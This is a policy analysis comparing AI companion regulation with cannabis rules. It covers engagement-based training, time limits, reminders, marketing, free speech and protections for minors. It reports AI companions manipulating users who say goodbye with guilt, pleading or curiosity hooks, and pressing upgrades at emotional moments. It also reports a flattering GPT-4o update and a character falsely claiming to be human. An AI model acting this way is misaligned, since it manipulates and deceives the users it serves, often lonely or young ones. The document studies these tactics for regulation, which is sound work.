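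Chai's reward models predicted whether users would keep talking, which would clearly violate a ban on training for engagement. Other methods are harder to classify. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update used a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, and Meta paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies. A company could also train on no such signals, release five versions and keep the one that brings the most people back. A ban would have to cover that choice too. But if it covered everything a company learns from users, the company couldn't use a complaint about a cruel reply to correct the model. The most workable rule would probably ban the use of specific signals, such as session length, message counts and return visits, and require companies to record any others they use.

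China's final text bans companies from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Few companies would write such a goal down, so it will be difficult to prove. The draft's consent rule might have had more effect, because it would have deprived companies of most of the conversations they train on. The final text still protects sensitive personal information, and people tell companions a good deal about their health.

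A regulator can also restrict features, much as Germany and Uruguay keep concentrates off the market instead of capping their strength. An inspector or an app store can easily check features by opening the app, but it is harder to choose which ones to restrict. Memory is a popular target, but it made little difference in the British trial. The evidence against voice is better, because the engaging voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial increased daily use. But many blind people use chatbots by voice.

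Unprompted messages are the best thing to limit. They reach people who have chosen not to be in a conversation, and people used Meta's characters more when the characters sent pictures unprompted. The student who has deleted her companion four times would be better off if it never wrote first. A company could get around a narrow rule by sending the message from the app instead of the character, or by offering a reward for logging in every day. The rule should therefore cover any message that isn't a reply, except one the user has scheduled.

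China requires a service to end the conversation promptly when a user asks to stop, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and forbids the service to prolong it. An inspector can test this quickly by saying goodbye and counting any further replies.

### Time limits

Limits on how much cannabis a person may buy or possess are common, and the equivalent for AI companions would be a daily limit on use. The company would measure use from its own logs, and a regulator would check a sample. No country imposes such a limit on adults. China limits how long minors may play video games, and companies there can check users' ages against a national identity system. Children get around the limit by registering with an adult's identity or phone number, according to Just Security.

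The gaming limits also show that a rule that looks strict on paper can achieve little. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed billions of hours of play before and after China tightened its limits in 2019 and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. Their data covered accounts of all ages and only one part of the industry, so they could have missed an effect on children. But they were looking for a fall in heavy use, which would also be the aim of a limit on companions.

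A limit on quantity can also change the product. Graham and colleagues warn that limiting the weight of cannabis but not its THC may encourage people to use more concentrated products. An AI companion company that could keep each user for only an hour would have a reason to make that hour more intense or show more advertisements. Users could evade the limit even more easily by opening a second account or another app.

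Time is also a poor measure of dependence, since a two-hour daily limit would interrupt the contented widower but not the student. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that how often young adults used a chatbot, and how their use changed over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. Similarly, a survey of 612 Chinese companion users, described by The Next Web, found that more frequent users were more attached to their companions. They were also less lonely, so attachment alone isn't a reason to cut off their access.

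A limit that users set for themselves would suit the student better. She could allow herself half an hour, or nothing after midnight, and the company would have to enforce her choice and make her wait a day before changing it. Many gambling regulators already require companies to let gamblers set limits or exclude themselves. The widower would face no limit unless he set one. The company would lose money when users limited themselves, so a regulator would need to check that the setting was easy to find and hard to undo.

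### Reminders and breaks

Reminders are the most common rule so far. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companions to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to repeat this every three hours in a long conversation. California's, in force since January 2026, adds a suggestion to take a break every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. China requires a reminder about time every two hours. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it is a separate duty that applies to everyone, and Just Security reads it the same way.

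Like the warnings that Washington's cannabis shops must give, these rules add information without changing the product. A regulator can check them easily by leaving a conversation running, but a company can comply in ways that make the notice less effective. It might restart the clock after every ten-minute pause, or let the companion deliver the notice in character, as an affectionate remark about being only an AI. Most people will never see the notice. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day, and someone who spent all of that in one session would still be an hour short of a three-hour notice.

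The reminder that a companion isn't human may be the least useful kind. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that it won't do much for people who knowingly sought out a chatbot, and could distress people who are already isolated. They aren't reporting an experiment, but their reasoning is sound, because a warning helps people who lack information, and Replika's users know what Replika is. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that disclosure rules assume a rational user, and that long use of a companion undermines this assumption. They would add friction to the product itself.

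Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied break reminders on an online slot machine, which showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before the message was introduced, but they were still only about 1% of those who saw it. In the cannabis label studies that Graham and colleagues reviewed, messages about addiction were the least effective, and some customers ignored warnings altogether. People in Canadian focus groups preferred warnings with specific numbers. If that carries over to AI companions, "you have talked for 14 hours this week" should work better than a general suggestion to rest.

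A reminder could instead appear when a user shows signs of dependence. China's rules also require this, with a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI. But dependence is difficult to recognise in a conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that the common signs in transcripts included seeking comfort from the AI and trusting its personal advice, which contented users also do. More alarming signs were rare and concentrated. Distress about attachment appeared 27 times, but in only two transcripts. Reminders triggered by the common signs would interrupt the widower every evening, while reminders triggered by the rare signs would miss most dependent users. The student's four deletions are easier to detect than either kind of sign, and a company can count them without reading her conversations.

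## Limits on marketing

Reminders don't limit how a company promotes its product. Canada forbids most promotion of cannabis, while American states with legal shops allow much more. Both sets of rules cover packaging, posters and online posts. An AI companion can also promote itself in conversation, by asking its user to stay or to pay for an upgrade.

### Cannabis promotion in Canada and the United States

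Canada's Cannabis Act bans promotion unless an exception applies. Companies may not use testimonials, show people or cartoon animals, or associate cannabis with glamour or excitement. They may give adults factual information or display a brand in places that minors can't enter and on websites that take steps to keep minors out. The packaging rules are stricter still. They require a plain colour, a standard THC symbol and a health warning, and allow very little branding beyond the product's name and a logo.

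Selling recreational cannabis is a federal crime in the United States, so no federal advertising code covers it and each state writes its own. California lets companies advertise wherever they can reasonably expect at least 71.6 percent of the audience to be 21 or over. An online channel with a million followers could therefore carry cannabis advertisements even if 284,000 of its followers were under 21.

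It is hard to tell how much Canada's stricter rules achieve. Emergency visits for hyperemesis jumped as shops multiplied in Ontario, even though a near-ban on promotion was in force throughout. The rise might have been larger with billboards and celebrity brands, but the federal rules took effect in every province at once, so there is no province without them for comparison. Plain packaging may also encourage stronger cannabis, because growers who can't use colour or pictures have little to compete on except price and the THC figure on the label.

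In *Exposure to Cannabis Marketing in Social and Traditional Media*, Whitehill, Trangenstein and colleagues (2020) surveyed adolescents in American states with legal shops. Those who had seen cannabis promotion on Instagram had more than twice the odds of having used the drug in the past year. But teenagers who already use cannabis are more likely to follow cannabis accounts, so the survey can't show that the promotion came first. Sheikhan, Pinto and colleagues (2021) found in *Compliance With Cannabis Act Regulations Regarding Online Promotion* that breaches were common in the online promotion of licensed companies, even under Canada's rules. Posts are easy to publish, and a regulator can act only on those it finds.

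Health claims are harder to control, because some are true for some patients and sellers often make them in person. For *Recommendations From Cannabis Dispensaries About First-Trimester Cannabis Use*, Dickson, Mansfield and colleagues (2018) had a caller phone 400 Colorado dispensaries and say that she was pregnant and had morning sickness. Sixty-nine percent recommended a cannabis product, although doctors advise against using cannabis in pregnancy. An inspector who looked only at packets and billboards would have missed these recommendations. Checking only a chatbot's advertisements could similarly miss health claims it makes in conversation.

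### What companions say when users leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave while it can still respond.

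To see how companions respond, the team had the AI model GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes. They judged 59 percent manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai, an average of 37.4 percent across the five apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

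Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. That fits the idea that the profit motive drives replies that discourage users from leaving, but Flourish is a single app built for a different purpose. Chai fits the idea less well. It had published its method for tuning replies to keep users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the other five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users write many of the characters on such platforms. A character may object to a goodbye because its author made it possessive. The company still decides which characters to feature, but the audit can't show that it set out to keep anyone from leaving.

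The manipulative replies also varied in seriousness. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. About 13 percent used the language of physical restraint, and such replies followed about one in 20 of all goodbyes on the five apps.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. The companion sent one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

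| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
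| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but the largest gain was only about 80 seconds. Participants had also been told to say goodbye, so they may have been easier to keep than people who needed to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so a company wouldn't need to build a relationship first.

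Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to talk again "maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

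The last column of the table provides the best argument for a rule. People said they would abandon an app that refused to let them go or claimed to need them, and bad publicity might be enough to make companies drop those replies. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not put them off the app, though they rated it more manipulative than the neutral farewell. Companies that respond to customers' complaints would therefore tend to keep the tactic that works best. People were rating a single exchange with a fictional app, and they might become less tolerant if they heard the same hint every night.

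### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined whole apps, including their menus, prices and notifications. From a list of more than 130, they chose the five most-used apps focused on simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script on each app, signing up, using the free features, paying for a subscription and cancelling it. Two researchers independently annotated recordings of the later stages.

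Annotators counted 276 dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company by steering users against their own interests. Of these, 87 involved missing or misleading information and 100 involved lopsided choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The other 89 did not fit the existing categories and included unskippable advertisements. Deciding what counts takes judgement, but the annotators disagreed on only 23.

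Some of these designs use the companion to sell. Replika places the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys things for it. Linky gives out its daily reward on the subscription page, so users have to see the prices to collect it. Four of the five apps did not make it clear how to cancel. Rauh and colleagues also found advertising that overstated what the apps could do, such as sample images better than those the apps produced and claims of "infinite" memory.

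The researchers told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel. HiWaifu's character expressed some hurt but walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. These are single replies from November 2025, and the researchers do not present them as a systematic test. Still, a user who wants to stop paying may first have to explain why to the product, whereas a gym or a newspaper would have to employ someone to ask her to stay.

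### Advertising inside the conversation

A company can place advertisements beside a chat, as Character.AI did, or use what people say in it to choose advertisements elsewhere, as Meta does. In conversational advertising, the promotion is part of the reply. Figueroa gives the example of a user who tells a companion about their low self-esteem and receives sympathy, then a recommendation for a beauty product. Even if the information about the product is accurate, the reply misleads the user because a paid message sounds like a friend's advice.

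Figueroa thinks companions have not yet fully adopted this kind of advertising, though general assistants have begun to experiment with it. Companions already use it to sell their own upgrades. He cites a test by the researcher Claire Boine, who used Replika in friendship mode. Within three minutes and 16 messages, the chatbot said it missed her and offered a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, suggestive image and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly.

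European law offers a starting point for his proposal to separate selling from intimate conversations and ban undisclosed promotion in them. Under Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if it hides a message's commercial purpose and this is likely to make them buy something they otherwise would not have. His American precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's 1997 case against R.J. Reynolds over Joe Camel, the cartoon that advertised its cigarettes and, he argues, disguised selling as children's entertainment.

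A ban on undisclosed promotion would be weaker than it seems, because a company could label a promotion "sponsored" and a lonely user who trusts her companion might still buy the product. Confining advertisements to a separate part of the screen would be stricter and closer to the separation Figueroa wants. A companion could still suggest a novel to someone who asks for one, provided nobody had paid for the suggestion. Regulators could check that from contracts and payment records without reading intimate conversations.

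Conversations with AI companions have commercial value even when they contain no advertisements. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, during Character.AI's bankruptcy, the Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit its users' chats.

### Licences, retention and the Replika complaint

The simplest rule forbids a chatbot to pose as a licensed professional. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked for an investigation of therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The coalition sent it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards across the country, according to the federation's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into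 Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025). California has since barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. An inspector can test compliance by asking a chatbot about its qualifications.

Characters that claim to be human are harder to regulate. In November 2026 Phillips asked characters on Character.AI whether they were human, and one playing Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Someone who has chosen to talk to Oscar Wilde is unlikely to believe this, but the same answer from a character called "therapist" could mislead a user in distress. Regulators therefore need to consider what the user might rely on.

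Fewer laws deal with manipulative retention. China's rules come closest to covering the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied, because they require a service to end a conversation promptly when the user asks. A California bill, SB 300, would include measures against manipulative engagement techniques and against fostering emotional dependence. It cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

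The main American complaint about the marketing of an AI companion concerns Replika. On January 28, 2025, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which owns Replika. Encode notes that they relied on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive trade practices. The first part of the complaint concerns ordinary advertising. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from people who did not exist, some with real people's social media handles.

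In the second part of the complaint, the groups argue that Replika's humanlike design leads users into unhealthy attachments. They also allege that its companions send blurred "romantic" images that lead to an offer of the premium version, and suggest upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). Boine had independently described the same sales technique. These remain allegations, and Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

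No FTC case against Luka seems to have followed. Anyone may ask the agency to investigate, but it does not have to act. When the groups filed the complaint, Chow thought it unclear how the agency would respond under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had argued in 2024 that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". In September 2025, however, the FTC ordered seven companies, not including Luka, to supply information about AI companions, including how the companies make money from engagement and what disclosures and advertising they use (Federal Trade Commission, 2025). Such an inquiry is not in itself an accusation of breaking the law.

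### The free-speech objection

Any American rule on what a companion may say will face a constitutional challenge. The argument against such a rule has four premises.

1. The First Amendment protects advertising as well as other speech.
2. A chatbot's replies are speech.
3. A rule against pleading with users or selling to them restricts those replies because of their content.
4. Courts usually strike down restrictions of that kind.

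The First Amendment gives advertising limited protection in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's test in Central Hudson (1980), advertising loses that protection if it is misleading or promotes something illegal. A government may restrict other advertising if it has a substantial interest, the restriction directly advances that interest, and it goes no further than necessary.

This test makes cannabis a poor precedent for AI companions. In Cocroft v. Graham (2024), a federal appeals court upheld Mississippi's restrictions on advertising by medical cannabis businesses because the drug was illegal under federal law. AI companions are legal, so a state that copied Canada's near-ban could not use that defence. The tobacco cases are a better guide. In Lorillard v. Reilly (2001), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts' limits on outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco near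 schools and playgrounds because they went further than necessary. Canada's constitution lets courts uphold reasonable limits on expression more readily, which is one reason its cannabis rules can be so strict.

Premise 2 is the most disputed. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that the design choices behind language models are legally indistinguishable from those behind video games and social media. The Supreme Court gave games full First Amendment protection in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011). In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), it treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected editorial judgement.

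But people write a game's script, whereas nobody at the company writes or reads a companion's reply before the user sees it. If the company says it never intended a companion's pleas for users to stay, it is difficult to treat them as the company's message, and if it did intend them, they look more like a sales technique. Justice Barrett's separate opinion in Moody raised a similar doubt about platforms that leave their decisions to AI. Even so, users have a right to receive speech, and a company can invoke that right whether or not the speech is its own.

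Even if a court accepted premises 1 and 2, the rule's defenders could still answer premises 3 and 4. Their most secure reply is that the First Amendment does not protect a company that falsely presents its chatbot as a therapist or hides that someone paid for a recommendation. Fentonmiller himself approves of the FTC's cases against DoNotPay, for advertising a "robot lawyer", and Workado, for exaggerating the accuracy of its AI detector. This reply is weaker for goodbye messages. "I would miss you deeply" is untrue of most software as far as anyone can tell, but a user who knows she is talking to software may not be deceived.

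The FTC proposed a much broader theory of deception in July 2026. Under its draft policy statement, AI developers probably commit false advertising if they steer a model towards goals its users don't expect without disclosing it. The FTC had the accuracy of answers in mind, but by the same logic a company that marketed a companion as a caring friend while training it to maximise time spent would be deceiving its customers. Techdirt objects that the agency has identified no deceived consumer, and that the same reasoning would threaten any newspaper that promises accuracy while exercising editorial judgement. A company could also satisfy the policy with a clear disclosure, without changing how its companion responds when users say goodbye.

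A state could also regulate conduct without restricting what a companion says. It could require companies to make cancelling as easy as subscribing, or to close the chat once a user says goodbye. The companion could still send any reply, but the user would have to reopen the chat to respond, which would weaken even a hint that the companion has one more thing to say. Because such a rule would not depend on the content of the reply, it ought to be easier to defend than a ban on guilt or flattery.

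The remaining reply is that the problem is one of product design. A ban on using session length as a training reward applies before the chatbot has written anything. A company could answer that training is how it decides what its chatbot will say, just as an editor decides what a newspaper prints. Courts have not settled this for chatbots, but the Ninth Circuit ruled on a related question in NetChoice v. Bonta (2025). It refused to block most of a California law on addictive social media feeds for minors, but blocked a provision on displaying counts of "likes". Whether courts allow a design rule could therefore depend on its details.

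### The Garcia ruling

The best-known American ruling on whether an AI companion's replies are speech came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

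The judge left open whether chatbots have free-speech rights until she had more evidence, although some reports say she ruled that they have none. A trial court's ruling on an early motion also does not bind other courts. Her treatment of the app as a product may matter more for regulation. She let the product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. A lawsuit or statute about how the app handles goodbyes or cancellations would fit this distinction better than one about a character's opinions.

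According to Figueroa, the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had settled in principle, so the judge never returned to the question with that evidence. No appeals court seems to have decided it since. The next test may involve a general assistant. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that several states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults. A court could rule for the states on the deception claims without deciding whether everything a chatbot writes is speech.

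## Protecting minors

Age limits are the least disputed of the rules that premise 5 covers, and every government that has legalised recreational cannabis has set one. American states chose 21, the same age as for alcohol. Canadian provinces set their own limits, from 18 to 21, according to *The implementation and public health impacts of cannabis legalization in Canada* (Hall, Stjepanović and colleagues, 2023). Germany legalised possession for adults in April 2024 without allowing shops, and kept its ban on use and possession by minors, according to *Risk factors for adolescent cannabis use following partial cannabis legalization in Germany*.

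### Identity checks in shops

Licensed cannabis shops seem to check identification well. Buller and colleagues (2016) sent young-looking adults without identification to 175 recreational shops in Colorado, and nearly all turned them away. There is little other research on cannabis shops, but tobacco researchers have run many such tests. *Preventing Smoking in Young People*, a review, describes an American study in which shops sold cigarettes to minors in 1.5 percent of 1,180 attempts when the clerk asked for proof of age, and in 64 percent of 712 attempts when the clerk did not. A regulator's main task is therefore to make sure that clerks ask.

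Test purchases help get shops to refuse underage buyers. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* describes a municipality that sent young-looking buyers to shops and told the shops the results. Refusals rose from 70.4 to 95.8 percent, compared with 80.0 to 85.2 percent in shops outside the programme. Cannabis shops have an added reason to comply because they can lose a valuable licence. Neither test purchases nor the threat of losing a licence stops an older friend from buying for a teenager.

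### Teenage use after legalisation

Teenagers could not legally buy cannabis before or after legalisation, but there was a fear that the adult market would spread to them. Contemporary Pediatrics (2024) describes an analysis of national school surveys with 207,781 respondents, which found no association between recreational legalisation and teenagers' current cannabis use. The odds ratio was 0.97 (1 means no difference), with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.10. For frequent use, the odds ratio was 0.98.

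A meta-analysis of 30 studies found a small increase in cannabis use after legalisation. In the more recent studies, the odds of past-month use were about 9 percent higher for adolescents and 22 percent higher for young adults. If past-month use among teenagers was 20 percent before legalisation, a 9 percent rise in the odds would bring it to 21.4 percent. An increase of that size falls within the confidence interval of the school survey analysis, so the two results do not conflict.

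There is also little sign of a national surge in teenage drug use. Use of most drugs fell sharply between 2020 and 2021 and has stayed near that low for five years, according to NIH's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens* (2025). In 2025, 26 percent of American twelfth-graders had used marijuana in the past year, about the same as in 2024. Legal shops spread to more states over this period, but the pandemic also kept teenagers away from their friends, so we can't isolate the shops' effect from this trend.

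In Canadian surveys of school pupils, past-year cannabis use was 17 percent in 2016/17 and 18 percent in 2018/19. The later survey came before Canada's market expanded in 2020, so it reflects the effect of legalisation more than that of commercial sale. Another survey, which Hall and colleagues also review, put recent use among people too young to buy cannabis legally at 20 percent in 2018, 10 percent in 2019 and 19 percent in 2020, but its samples were so small that these swings could be chance. The comparison between Quebec and provinces that allowed edibles and extracts is less reassuring. *Legalizing Youth-Friendly Cannabis Edibles and Extracts and Adolescent Cannabis Use* found that teenage use in those provinces rose by 3.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 26 percent, and that teenagers there came to see cannabis as less harmful.

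Overall, teenage cannabis use stayed flat or rose slightly, which is a fair result for a policy that opened hundreds of shops. But it is weak evidence that age limits reduce use, because cannabis was already completely banned for teenagers before the shops opened.

Quebec offers a more direct test, because it raised its minimum age from 18 to 21 in January 2020. Nguyen and Mital (2022), included in the review *Understanding youth and young adult cannabis use in Canada post-legalization*, compared 1,005 young people there with others elsewhere in Canada. Use in the past three months rose among 18- to 20-year-olds in Quebec, but by about half as much as in other provinces. Use did not change significantly among 15- to 17-year-olds, who were already under the minimum age. The sample was small, and Quebec also kept edibles off sale. Still, the results are what one would expect if an age limit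 works mainly on people who could otherwise buy legally from a shop.

A new age limit on AI companions would resemble Quebec's change more than legalisation, since it would take a legal product away from people who already use it.

### Small children and edibles

The clearest harm to minors was to children far too young to buy cannabis themselves. In *Unintentional Pediatric Cannabis Exposures After Legalization of Recreational Cannabis in Canada* (2022), Myran's team counted emergency visits for cannabis poisoning among Ontario children under 10.

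| Period | Length | Visits | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before legalisation | 33 months | 81 | 2.5 |
| Flower and oils on sale | 16 months | 124 | 7.8 |
| Edibles also on sale | 14 months | 317 | 22.6 |

The last period began just before the pandemic, which kept children at home more, and doctors may have become quicker to suspect cannabis. But *Pediatric Hospitalizations for Unintentional Cannabis Poisonings and All-Cause Poisonings*, which covers 3.4 million children aged 0 to 9 in four provinces, found that hospitalisations for these cannabis poisonings rose much more where shops sold edibles than in the province that banned them, although lockdowns reached all four. The numbers are small for a province of more than 14 million people, but a poisoned toddler can have seizures or trouble breathing.

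Identity checks could not have prevented these poisonings, because adults bought the gummies legally and took them home, where children mistook them for sweets. Quebec's ban on edibles protected small children better than any check on buyers could, and rules on packaging and the dose per package also directly affect the risk. A study that measured only teenage use would have missed these poisonings.

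### The till and the phone

Cannabis buyers have to pass an age check each time they return to a shop for more, and the clerk can compare their face with their ID. A companion app usually checks age once, remotely, and then serves whoever is holding the phone for as long as the account lasts. A teenager refused by one app can download another within a minute, which is easier than travelling to a second shop. People who run open-weight models at home face no age check.

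A companion company has some advantages over a cannabis shop, though. It handles every message, so it may notice later that a supposed adult is doing eighth-grade homework, while a shop loses sight of its customers when they leave. The company can also offer minors a version without romance or unprompted messages, whereas a shop can only refuse to serve a 15-year-old.

Better checks at sign-up will not prevent the kind of access that led to the poisonings. A child who opens a companion on a parent's tablet is in much the same position as one who finds the gummies, because an adult passed the age check and the product then reached the child. Requiring users to confirm their age again from time to time would help, though it would somewhat annoy adults.

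### How many minors use companions

The most quoted figure, that 72 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once, comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's media. The questionnaire defined companions as digital friends or characters that users can talk to whenever they want, but according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) this could include ChatGPT and Claude. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general assistants, and that the figure may be somewhat inflated.

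Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), avoids this problem by asking what children do with AI. It covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Eighty-six percent had used some form of AI, and 37 percent of those users, or about 32 percent of all the children, had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems. A quarter of the children who had used AI this way, or about 8 percent of all the children, sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did.

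Twenty percent of the children who used AI, and 42 percent of those who used it daily, said that going without it for a month would be hard. The question covered all uses of AI, including homework help, so it doesn't measure attachment to a companion. Fifty-four percent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of children who used AI less than once a month or never, but the survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

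Existing age limits have not kept younger children out. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet close to half of American children aged 9 to 12 have tried a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The share who had tried one was 36 percent at age 9 and 73 percent at 13. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, concludes that age gating does not appear to be working. Its survey also gives a reason for calm, as only 11 percent of teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it a lot, and just 4 percent of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without.

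Figures from other countries are similar, though they include young adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent of the more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 whom Gallup surveyed in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led them to AI. Most of these users gave the relationship a medium rating. In a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026).

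A reasonable estimate is therefore that a third of minors have used AI as a confidant at least once. It is unknown how many use a companion heavily, because the surveys ask about days or months rather than hours, and no company has published the distribution of hours among its users under 18.

### Garcia, Raine and the settlements

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that they had released a product that made children dependent and did not respond properly when her son spoke of suicide. A judge let most of her claims proceed but did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.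 They did not publish the terms, and no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint, as Branch recounts in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages about self-harm but never ended the conversations, and that ChatGPT deepened his dependence on it. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

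Both mothers attended the Senate committee vote on a federal ban in April 2026, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). Suicide rarely has a single cause, and lawsuits present one side's account, so the cases can't show how often a chatbot contributes to a death. They do show that a rule would have to cover general assistants as well as dedicated companions. Garcia's case concerns a dedicated companion, but Raine's concerns a general assistant, which a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered.

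### What companies and regulators have done

Character.AI made the largest change of any company. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. They could still use characters to make stories and videos. The company said it would estimate users' ages with its own model and tools from outside suppliers.

Nobody has published an evaluation of the change. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users before it and about 12 million after, but minors hold only about a tenth of the company's American accounts. If they made up the same share of users worldwide, losing all of them would explain about 2 million of the 8 million drop. Some minors surely gave a false age, so the true share may be higher. The drop also does not show what the teenagers did next. They might have moved to another app, used a general assistant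 or spent the time with friends. A survey of former users would have been more informative than any count.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry of September 2025 could supply some of the missing information, because companies have to answer its questions but not those of researchers. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children before and after release, and how they enforce their own age limits.

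Most of the state companion laws add protections for minors. California requires break reminders only for users a company knows are minors, and the company must also take reasonable steps to keep its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. A company that never checks ages knows of fewer minors and therefore has fewer duties. New York's law avoids this problem by protecting all users alike, but it gives children no extra protection.

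California's legislature also passed a bill in 2025 that would have kept companions from minors unless the company could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a total ban. Two Virginia bills on minors and companion chatbots failed in 2026, and the legislature sent them for study, as its policy analyst Kira Allmann explains in Hendrix (2026), *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have lobbied over the wording of such laws and sought exemptions for some of their key products.

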